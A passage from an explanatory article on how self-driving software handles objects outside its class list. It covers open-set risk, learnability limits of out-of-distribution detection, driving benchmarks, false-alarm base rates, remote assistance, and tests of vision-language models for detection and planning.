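the share of the territory labelled "car" that lies nowhere near a known car.

Suppose there are only two features, so that *S* is a circle of radius 10, and the training cars fill a circle of radius 1 inside it. A classifier that splits *S* in half with a straight line and labels everything on one side a car accepts an area of 157. The known cars fill only 3.1 of that, so the open space risk is 98%. Accepting only a circle of radius 1.5 around the known cars lowers the risk to 56%, but the classifier will then reject some unusual cars. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the open space risk plus a weighted penalty for errors on known examples.

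Someone has to choose the weight, the size of the ball and how far counts as "far". The formula also treats every part of the open space as equally important, but many of the unknown objects on a real road lie close to known classes, as e-scooter riders do to pedestrians. A classifier could therefore have a low open space risk and still be wrong about most unknown objects.

### When detection can't be learned

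Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that, apart from trivial cases, software trained only on known objects cannot always approach the lowest possible error as its training data grows if unknown objects may come from any source. This is because known and unknown objects can produce the same sensor data. Suppose ten lidar points could come equally well from a crouching pedestrian or from a sack of rubbish, which isn't on the class list. The best answer is "unknown" if sacks are common and "pedestrian" if they are very rare. The training data contains no sacks, so no algorithm can work out from it how common they are.

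Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result that holds even when known and unknown objects never coincide, under three assumptions. First, the available classifiers must have limited flexibility, meaning there is a largest number of points they can label in every possible way (a finite VC dimension). Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet this condition. Second, for any given point, at least one classifier must be able to reject it. Third, there must be no limit to how many different points a classifier can accept. Roughly, any finite set of known examples leaves gaps, and an unknown object could lie in any of them.

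The proof fails if only finitely many inputs are possible, which is true of a digital camera. But a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^24,082 forms, so this exception is of little practical help. Fang and colleagues also show that if known objects can be distributed in only finitely many ways, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can do nearly as well as possible both on the known objects and on every kind of unknown object that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

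Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can collect any number of examples before it stops. But they also show that detection becomes learnable if known and unknown objects are always more than some fixed distance apart. The algorithm can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unknown object, and with enough examples it rejects hardly any known ones.

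This justifies the distance methods as long as the gap exists. The gap probably exists between a car and an armchair at close range. At longer range, lidar may return only ten points from a person, and a delivery robot and a litter bin can look the same. These theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee across a whole range of possible worlds, so they don't show that a detector will do badly on actual streets. That has to be tested by experiment.

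### Chairs, buckets and surfboards

The dataset *CODA* (2022) contains 1,500 real driving scenes, each with about four unusual objects drawn from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets scored at most 12.8% in mean average recall, a measure of how many objects they find and how accurately they box them. A detector designed to find unknown objects also failed to identify them reliably. These results are now old, and Nekrasov and colleagues note that some of the unusual objects, such as traffic cones, may also appear in training data.

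*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stricter test using 100 web images that show 26 kinds of unexpected object. Software has to mark every pixel belonging to something outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes. The correct labels are secret so that nobody can tune software to them. An earlier dataset, LostAndFound, inconsistently treated children as unknown objects but other people as known.

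Chan and colleagues concede that their definition is sometimes unclear because the boundaries between cars, vans and rickshaws are fuzzy. To decide that an object is unknown, someone must decide that no class covers it. Whether the street trader's food cart is unknown is therefore as undecided as whether any listed class covers it.

Nekrasov and colleagues tested five standard methods for detecting unknown objects in lidar scans. They recorded 70 drives past objects absent from the training data. In 68 drives, they had placed the objects, including a computer monitor and a surfboard, on quiet roads. In the other two, the objects were already on public roads. A typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to the unknown object. The best method scored 5.2 out of 100 on the main measure, average precision calculated point by point.

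In April 2026 Li and colleagues reached 61.3 on the same secret test recordings. They took patches of road from ordinary scans, raised some of the points into smooth random bumps, and trained a network to flag the bumps. They also corrected for some classes having thousands of times more points than others. On a separate set of recordings, the full method scored 74.2. A network trained only on leftover objects that had no class, such as bins and parking meters, scored 2.1 there, apparently because it had learned to flag only a few kinds of street furniture.

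The improvement is smaller than it looks, because it came from fewer false alarms and not from finding more objects. Li and colleagues' method found 25.6% of the unknown objects, while using the highest logit had found 26.1%. An object counts as found only if the software outlines it fairly accurately, so a car might still avoid some of the rest. Going by the published scores, the highest-logit method raised about 89 false alarms for each object it found, against about 1.5 for the new method. The chairs and buckets in this test also resemble bumps on a road, so the method may do less well on objects of other shapes, such as a hanging cable.

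Most of these tests took place in good conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) therefore introduced a benchmark with more varied weather and scenes. Chan and colleagues had already included some snow and darkness in a second set of pictures, but left 85 pictures of night and extreme weather out of their main experiments.

### One real alarm in 11,000

False alarms matter so much because unknown objects are rare. Suppose one object in a million is unknown, and a detector flags 90% of unknown objects and 1% of known ones. Among ten million objects, ten are unknown, and the detector flags nine of them. It also flags 1% of the others, which is about 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

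(0.9 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.00009,

or about one in 11,000. At the threshold Kösel and colleagues used, ALOOD flags 5% of known objects and about 63% of unknown ones, so only about one alarm in 80,000 would be real. A company could estimate the one-in-a-million figure for its own streets in the same way as the missing mass.

Benchmarks hide the problem of false alarms because their designers fill them with unknown objects. In Chan and colleagues' 100 pictures, unknown objects cover nearly 14% of the pixels. If a detector flagged 90% of those pixels and 1% of the rest, about 94% of its flags would be correct. Lidar scans are more realistic. Li and colleagues' method flags 3.3% of ordinary points when it is set to catch 95% of the unknown points in the test recordings. In a scan of 100,000 points with 40 unknown ones, that means 38 correct flags and about 3,300 false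 ones.

Half the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged about one known object in 1.1 million. If its errors were independent from one look to the next, waiting for three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million, and 42% of alarms would be real. But the errors aren't independent, because an oddly trimmed hedge looks just as odd a tenth of a second later.

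### Looking for any obstacle

Many false alarms are harmless, such as when the software flags an ordinary parked car as unknown but the robotaxi keeps the same distance from it as from any parked car. Planning often depends only on whether something is in the way, and detecting that avoids much of the base-rate problem because obstacles are common. If one in twenty of the places the software checks contained an obstacle, the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would make 83% of alarms real.

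Chan and colleagues made a separate test for obstacles on the road, partly to avoid arguments about which objects are unknown. The software must mark anything on the road that a car shouldn't drive over in each of 327 pictures. The 31 kinds of obstacle include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and on average they fill only a thousandth of the picture.

Occupancy detection applies the idea in three dimensions. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which ones contain something. A lidar pulse that returns from 30 metres away shows that something is there and that the path to it was clear. The software doesn't need to classify an object to detect it this way, so the armchair and the food cart both show up as occupied cells. Occupancy can also show that an assumption based on an object's class is wrong. The towed pickup kept filling part of the next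 lane, regardless of how the software predicted a pickup would move.

Occupancy methods can miss small objects. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a brick can lie between them. Steam from a manhole can also register as an obstacle, because it can return pulses much as a wall does. Nor does occupancy show where things will go. A delivery robot standing on a crossing fills the same cells whether or not it is about to set off.

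### Soft, heavy or alive

Like the catch-all class "other", an "unknown" label gives the planner no information about whether the object ahead is soft, heavy or alive. Uber's software labelled Elaine Herzberg "other" several times without slowing the car.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such properties directly with *VOLA*, a system from the Technical University of Munich. VOLA gives each pixel two ranks instead of a class. Drivability runs from 6 for the car's own lane, through lanes it could legally move into and lanes behind a red light, down to 0 for places it can't go. Vulnerability runs from 0, where there is nothing to hit, to 4 for people and animals with no protection.

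VOLA uses the vision-language model Qwen3.5 without generating any text. It takes the model's internal activations for each 32-by-32-pixel patch, from a layer a little past the middle of the network, and a small extra network turns them into a sharp map. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained VOLA on 3,752 frames from the CARLA simulator, where the identity of every object and the connections between lanes are already known.

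They then tested it on objects that were not in its training data, using Chan and colleagues' 100 photographs and a simulated set called StreetHazards. The table gives the percentage of these objects' pixels that received the correct vulnerability rank. In each row, the rival figure is the best result from four conventional networks trained on the same ranks.

| Vulnerability rank | Photographs, VOLA | Photographs, best rival | Simulated, VOLA | Simulated, best rival |
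|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: unprotected people and animals | 77.5 | 69.6 | 54.9 | 48.1 |
| 3: cars, trucks and buses | 92.3 | 90.0 | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| 2: walls and other heavy structures | not tested | not tested | 79.2 | 86.9 |
| 1: light obstacles and roadside structures | 38.3 | 25.8 | 78.9 | 70.7 |

Averaged over the ranks, VOLA scored 69.4% on the photographs, against 57.1% for the best competing system. Existing vision-language systems given the rank descriptions as text, without extra training, scored at most 53.9%. On familiar objects, VOLA was about as good as the conventional networks, so its advantage comes from the language model's general knowledge, which helps with objects the training data doesn't cover.

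The weak result for light obstacles matters because mattresses and boxes are typical road debris. Nearly a quarter of the pixels on people and animals in the photographs also got the wrong rank. VOLA marked 98.6% of the unknown objects' pixels as places not to drive, but this result is less informative than it looks, because the conventional networks scored within about a point of it and a map that marked the entire road as impassable would have scored 100%.

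A child and a wallaby also both get a rank of 4, which doesn't help a car decide whether to swerve. A concrete wall ranks below a car, although the robotaxi's passengers might well prefer to hit the car. Neither attribute covers how an object might move, which was the problem with the kangaroo and the delivery robot. Zhang, Gao and colleagues say other attributes could be added. They also say VOLA isn't yet connected to a planner, so nobody knows whether it would make a car drive better.

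Still, attributes suit the planner better than names do, because they can be settled even for an undecided case like the food cart.

### When caution causes trouble

Whether a car should treat unidentified objects as dangerous by default depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If *p* is the probability that an object is dangerous to hit, braking is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of hitting it exceeds the harm of braking. If only one alarm in 11,000 is real, hard braking makes sense only if a collision would be more than 11,000 times as harmful as the braking. That may be true on an empty street where a child could be in the road, but it is much less likely on a freeway with a lorry close behind.

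When a car brakes for nothing, drivers call it phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a car that passed 500 objects an hour and braked at every alarm would brake needlessly five times an hour. Its passengers would stop trusting it, and the drivers behind would sometimes hit it.

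Braking gently for a false alarm does less harm than braking hard, so much weaker evidence can justify it. It also gives the car more time to observe the object, and one that is ambiguous at 60 metres is often obvious at 30. A car that brakes gently, losing 2 metres per second of speed every second, stops in 48 metres from 50 km/h and in 213 metres from 105 km/h. The second distance is longer than the usual range of lidar, so braking gently is much less useful on a freeway.

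A car that stops for an object also needs a way to start again. A robotaxi that waits for a mattress to move will block the lane until somebody comes. Going round it may mean crossing a solid line or entering the oncoming lane, which the car's rules normally forbid. Most operators let a person decide what the car should do.

### Asking a person

In Waymo's remote assistance, the car sends a question and live pictures to an agent in a control centre. The agent answers or suggests a path, and the software keeps driving. This is a good remedy for an undecided case, because a person can see that there is room to pass a food cart without deciding what to call it.

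Asking a remote agent works only at low speed or at a standstill, because a car on a freeway travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds an answer might take. The agent sees the scene through the car's cameras and answers a question generated by the software. Either can mislead the agent, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

Many cars can need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 that day, but sometimes requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams. When an event makes one car need help, the rest of the fleet tends to need it too, so a company needs more control-centre staff than an average day requires.

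A more basic weakness is that the car has to detect when it needs help. The network that labelled a chair "other vehicle" did so with high confidence, so a car using it would not have called anyone. Lowering the threshold for calling would produce more calls, nearly all of them unnecessary. In a fleet that meets 50 million objects a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 500,000 calls a day. At 30 seconds each, they would fill about 520 eight-hour shifts, and an agent would see a real unknown object about once every 12 shifts. An agent who always answered "nothing unusual, carry on" would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every unknown object.

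## Can vision-language models recognise what nobody listed?

A control-centre agent can describe an unfamiliar object in a few words, even if the car's software has no class for it. Vision-language models can do something similar without a person. They are trained on images and text from the web, where people have named far more things than a labelling team could. If a model can describe a food cart or a towed pickup, a company might not need a complete class list.

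### How pictures and words are matched

ALOOD marks the position of each class using CLIP, a model with two parts. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP is trained to match the pictures in a batch with their captions. It computes a similarity score *s* for every pairing, divides the scores by a constant τ, and uses softmax to turn each picture's scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the true caption and lowers the rest, so matching pictures and captions end up with similar lists.

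Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, derive the score that perfect training would give a picture *x* and a caption *c*:

*s*(*x*, *c*) = τ · log( *p*(*c* | *x*) / *p*(*c*) ) + *b*(*x*).

Here *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that someone would write the caption for this picture, and *p*(*c*) is how common the caption is overall. The last term depends only on the picture, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest. The score therefore measures how much the picture raises a caption's probability, rather than how probable the caption is.

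Open-vocabulary detection, which finds objects matching any word or phrase a user supplies, applies this matching to parts of a picture. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, OWLv2. It cuts the picture into small patches and encodes each one as numbers. From each patch's numbers, it calculates a box and a list of numbers describing the box's contents, then compares that list with the encoded form of each word or phrase supplied. An engineer can look for a new kind of object by typing its name, without retraining the detector. OWLv2 was trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text.

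Open-ended detectors don't need to be given category names, because a language model writes a label for each region. Vision-language-action models output a path for the car to follow, sometimes after writing out some reasoning.

### A tyrannosaurus on the crossing

Suppose a person in an inflatable tyrannosaurus costume steps onto a crossing, and an engineer has supplied three phrases. The probabilities in the table are invented, but the calculation follows the formula above.

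| Phrase | Share of all captions | Share of captions people would give this picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| a dinosaur | 0.01% | 20% | 2,000 |
| a person in a dinosaur costume | 0.0002% | 40% | 200,000 |

Softmax divides the probability in proportion to the ratios, so the third phrase gets 99%. If the engineer had supplied only the first two phrases, "a dinosaur" would get 99.9%. "A person" is true of the figure, but few people would caption the photograph that way, and the phrase is so common that the picture hardly raises its probability.

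The engineer could tell the software to give the label "a dinosaur" almost no weight on a public road, or to treat it as a person. Either fix would work only if somebody expected the label to come up. An open-ended model could write "a person in a dinosaur costume" unprompted, but the planner would then need a rule for people in costumes or a way to recognise that the rule for pedestrians applies. A vision-language-action model could directly output a path that stops before the crossing.

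### Better results on rare classes

Web knowledge clearly helps with objects that are on the class list but rare in the recordings. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Waabi, combined OWLv2 with lidar and with Metric3Dv2, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel. One branch of their system proposes objects from the lidar data. The other uses the estimated distances to place OWLv2's flat boxes in space, then corrects their positions by searching the lidar data along each box's line of sight. A final stage merges and refines the two sets of proposals.

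FOMO-3D was tested on 18 classes in nuScenes. The table compares its average precision with that of the best earlier method for rare classes, which also used lidar and cameras.

| Class | Earlier method | FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Adults | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Construction workers | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Strollers | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| Children | 8.8 | 29.8 |
| Pushable or pullable objects | 58.1 | 50.0 |

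For the rarest group of classes, the average rose from 20.0 to 27.6. It fell to 12.2 when Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained only on driving pictures, which is good evidence that the improvement comes from the web data. On the company's own highway recordings, which cover distances up to 230 metres, the score for people rose from 58.4 with lidar alone to 68.7.

In one nuScenes scene, software using lidar alone labelled a child as an adult. OWLv2 found the child but also reported a traffic cone that wasn't there. The combined system kept the child and dropped the cone, so checking a vision-language model's detections against another sensor's data can filter out some false ones.

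OWLv2 also confused trucks with trailers. Yang and colleagues suggest that people on the web describe the two in similar terms, whereas a driving dataset has to separate them. A model trained on ordinary usage learns a word's ordinary meaning, which may differ from an engineer's definition. For example, Argoverse 2 classes an ambulance as a truck, but few people writing captions would call it one.

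FOMO-3D is also too slow to run in real time. It is strong evidence about recognising children and construction workers, but because its class list is fixed, it doesn't test whether such a model can recognise something outside the list.

### Manhole covers and fallen wires

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *OpenAD*. They took 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets, including nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's, and labelled 6,597 objects that the original teams had left out, such as open manhole covers, cement blocks, tangled wires on the ground, and bicycles hanging from the backs of cars. Together with the objects that already had labels, these cover 206 categories.

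A detection counts only if the box is close enough to the right place and the name is close enough to the right label. Xia and colleagues compare the name with the label using CLIP to avoid penalising synonyms. The table gives average recall on scenes from nuScenes, and "unfamiliar" objects are those whose category was absent from the nuScenes training data. All the systems use lidar and cameras.

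| System | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classes (BEVFusion) | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Open-vocabulary, with words supplied | 30.0 | 12.7 |
| Open-ended, writing its own labels | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Fixed classes and open-vocabulary combined | 62.7 | 12.1 |

The score of zero makes the fixed-class detector look worse than it is. The detector can only output names from its list, so it would score nothing for a cement block even if it drew a perfect box around the block and called it a barrier, which might still have been enough for a car to steer round it.

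The open-vocabulary detectors would probably have done worse on objects that nobody had listed. Xia and colleagues supplied them with the common categories from all five datasets, plus the phrases "object that affects traffic" and "others", so some objects unfamiliar to a system trained on nuScenes must have been on another dataset's list. The two general phrases were presumably less useful for the remaining objects, since photograph captions rarely include a phrase like "object that affects traffic".

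The way the researchers found the unusual objects also favours language models. A multimodal language model picked out the scenes and people then checked its choices, so an object the model missed might never have entered the test. Even with that advantage, the three models that Xia and colleagues tried as labellers, GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and InternVL 1.5, often had trouble identifying open manholes and fallen wires. Lidar doesn't reliably detect a cable lying close to the road surface either, so a car may have no second sensor that can detect it.

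Open-world detectors also reported things that don't matter to a driver, such as the sky, and drew several boxes around parts of one object. Running a fixed-class detector alongside them and deleting duplicates kept the good results for familiar objects. These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and a recall of about 12 leaves a lot of room for improvement, so newer ones may well do better.

### Familiar things that look wrong

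Lin and colleagues think testing these models on rare categories is a mistake. Nobody can list the categories in billions of training captions, so a tester can't be sure a rare object is new to the model. They look instead for common objects that a model has learned poorly, either because the object is incidental to the scene or because it appears in an unusual form. The legs of the woman under the Cruise taxi would be an extreme example of an unusual form.

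To find such objects, they used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score labelled objects in everyday photographs and driving scenes. An object went into the hard set if, for both models, its correct label scored below a threshold or some other label scored higher. The collection has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Each object gets two, one asking whether the picture contains it and the other whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

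OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 92% of questions correctly on ordinary examples and 65% on the hard set. Google's Gemini fell from 91% to 64%, and most of the other eight models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the hard set. Counting accuracy was lower still, with GPT-4o giving the right number of objects in 36% of pictures from the hard set and only 48% of ordinary pictures.

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose by about ten points, but GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92% to 78%. A company therefore couldn't assume that more reasoning would improve its model's visual recognition.

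The drop is partly due to the test's design, because Lin and colleagues chose objects that two vision-language models had already given low scores. Several of the models they tested also share CLIP's image encoder or use a similar one. Some of the objects may be hard for people to spot too. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their successors are generally much stronger. The result still matters for driving because the objects belonged to common categories, such as people and vehicles, where a careful driver would expect very few misses.

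### Do they drive better?

A planning task can test a model's general knowledge without requiring it to name anything. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, released 4,021 recordings of unusual situations for this purpose in *WOD-E2E*. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and language models flagged 6,888 miles as unusual. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, roughly 0.03% of the driving. The recordings include animals, furniture on the road, construction zones and cyclists losing control.

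A planner receives pictures from eight cameras and has to predict where the car should go over the next five seconds. For each scene, trained raters gave three possible paths marks out of ten, deducting points for danger, breaking the law, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A planner's path earns the marks of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At speeds above about 40 km/h, "close enough" after five seconds means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. Beyond that, the marks are multiplied by

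0.1^(*d* − 1),

where *d* is the larger of the two errors divided by its allowance. If a path is 2.1 metres to the side of one rated 10, *d* is 1.17 and the score is 6.8. The planner gets the best result from the three rated paths, averaged over two moments, with a minimum of 4.

This suits unfamiliar objects better than the usual measures, which need labelled boxes to check whether the car would hit anything. Xu and colleagues point out that a flock of birds has no sensible box. The table shows the entries they describe in detail.

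| Planner | Built on a language model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | no | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | no | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | no | 7.54 |

The winner, Poutine, uses a language model, but the other two planners that use one did no better than those without. Poutine's lead may also come partly from its training, which used the competition's own score as the reward. AutoVLA's training instead rewarded staying close to the recorded path. If web knowledge were decisive in unusual situations, the planners with language models should have had a clearer advantage here.

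The score also has weaknesses. A path far from all three rated ones gets a 4 whether it is harmless or leads to a collision. Because the planner predicts from a recording, nothing in the scene reacts to what it does.

In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a two-model driving system in the CARLA simulator, where other road users do react. One model looks at the scene and writes an instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly left past a construction site. The second model turns the instruction into a path. The system scored 90.7 on a benchmark of 220 routes, against 85.9 for the best earlier system, SimLingo. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

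On 80 routes with unusual situations, the average score rose from 83.9 to 91.9. Most of the gain came from construction zones (62.7 to 96.5), road accidents (68.9 to 86.3) and blocked junctions (76.9 to 100). For jaywalking pedestrians the score fell from 100 to 95. Each type of situation had only five or ten routes, so one bad drive could account for a drop of that size.

These situations are unusual arrangements of familiar objects, as were many of the crashes in which software had identified the vehicles correctly. SteerVLA's results are encouraging for such cases, but they are not evidence of how it handles objects missing from a list. On real recordings from nuScenes, the system's predicted positions were off by 0.40 metres on average, slightly worse than the best rival's 0.37.

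### Two and a half seconds

SteerVLA needed 2.51 seconds on one graphics processor to produce an answer. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a car would travel 35 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 73 metres at 105 km/h. Gao and colleagues hadn't tried to make the system faster and plan to do so with standard methods. Engineers can also train a smaller, faster model to copy a large one, as Yang and colleagues propose for FOMO-3D. It isn't clear how much of the large model's knowledge about rare objects the small one would learn, because those objects would also be rare in its training examples.

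Companies can already use slow models away from the road. Yang and colleagues recommend FOMO-3D for labelling recordings automatically, which would shorten the relabelling needed after a new class is added. Waymo reports that its researchers use Gemini to search their driving logs for unusual objects. They also used it to rate how rare the scenes in several public datasets were, and their own dataset scored as the rarest. Gemini and the Waymo dataset both come from Alphabet companies, so this result needs independent confirmation.

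Waymo's researchers have also built experimental driving models on Gemini. One of them, EMMA, handles planning, detection and road understanding together, and Xu and colleagues used a much simplified version as a baseline in their competition. Success in these tests does not show that a model would be safe on public roads, where it would have to work at full speed with passengers on board.

### What happens to the list?

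Open-vocabulary detection still needs a list, although the list is much easier to extend. In *VLA-R*, Seong, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave a small off-road robot an "open-world" detector and a dozen or so words, including "tree", "stump" and "bush", plus "obstacle" for anything hard to label. In dense woodland where it had never trained, the robot avoided 93% of the obstacles it met, against 81% when they replaced the detector with a conventional image network. The robot didn't have to name anything correctly, because its software chose movements directly from the detector's numbers. This result is promising for cars, but a slow robot among trees has far more time and room for error than a car in traffic.

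Open-ended models offer a better answer to the problem of missing classes because they write their own descriptions and, like people, can combine ordinary words to describe almost anything. Such a model could report a "man pushing a broken-down hatchback with one hand through the window" without anyone having listed it. OpenAD's results show that these models still miss most unfamiliar objects under its strict scoring. But these are ordinary detection errors that better training could reduce, and no argument about meaning rules that out.

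The car then has to respond to the object it has described. If the planner has rules for 30 classes, software must match every description to one of them, and the company is again claiming that its classes cover whatever turns up. A model that produces the path itself avoids this step, but it can describe a scene correctly and still produce a bad path. When Gao and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a construction site blocking the lane, it described the scene roughly correctly but struggled to work out what the car should do next.

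General knowledge can correct some false assumptions about a class. Many web pages mention that kangaroos hop, so a language model could supply a fact that Volvo's engineers had no reason to use in Sweden. But most web data shows typical cases. Wheelchair users in photographs generally face the way they are going, so a model trained on those photographs may make the same mistake about Treviranus's friend as the systems she tested.

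Things that are rare on the road may also be rare on the web, though not always to the same degree. People like photographing the unusual, so dinosaur costumes are probably more common online than on crossings, while fewer people photograph a dull hazard such as a wire across a lane. Lin and colleagues add that training mostly links words to the main subject of a picture. If so, a model will learn less about how things look if they usually sit unnoticed in the background, where drivers often first see hazards.

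### A judgement without a rule

If a vision-language model is asked whether the street trader's food cart is a vehicle, it will answer based on how people have used "vehicle" in a vast number of other cases. People extend words to new things in much the same way. Since the question has no correct answer, a sensible decision is the most anyone could ask for. Waismann's argument leaves room for a system that decides new cases reasonably well as they arise.

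However, when people settle a new case, the decision can become public and last. After the High Court held that a Segway was a carriage, later riders on British pavements could find out how the law classed their machines. A model's answer, by contrast, may change with the wording of the question. GPT-4o's answers got worse when Lin and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, and its ability to recognise ODD conditions also varied widely with the prompt. If a model called the cart a vehicle in one frame and part of a pedestrian in the next, the car could have the same problem as Uber's software, which kept changing Elaine Herzberg's label. Engineers could make the software keep its first answer, but that answer might be worse than a later one.

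Someone verifying a fixed-class system can at least read the definition of "pedestrian" and check the labels against it. A vision-language model has no written definition, because its classifications depend on billions of parameters adjusted during training. The verifier could collect its answers to 10,000 scenes, but its answer about a food cart doesn't determine its answer about a motorised suitcase, and the next software release might change both. Rules written from the collected answers would have the same kind of gaps as the fixed-class definitions.

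Most of the tests can't be used here, because they need a correct answer for every object. Lin and colleagues take their answers from the labels of existing datasets, and Xia and colleagues use labels that people have checked, so an object whose category is undecided is either left out or given a label that somebody had to choose. Waymo's raters could include the food cart, because they score the car's path and can agree that the car left the trader enough room without agreeing on what he was pushing. But the variety of their scores is limited by the scenes they see, which Waymo found with its existing detection software and with searches for particular objects.
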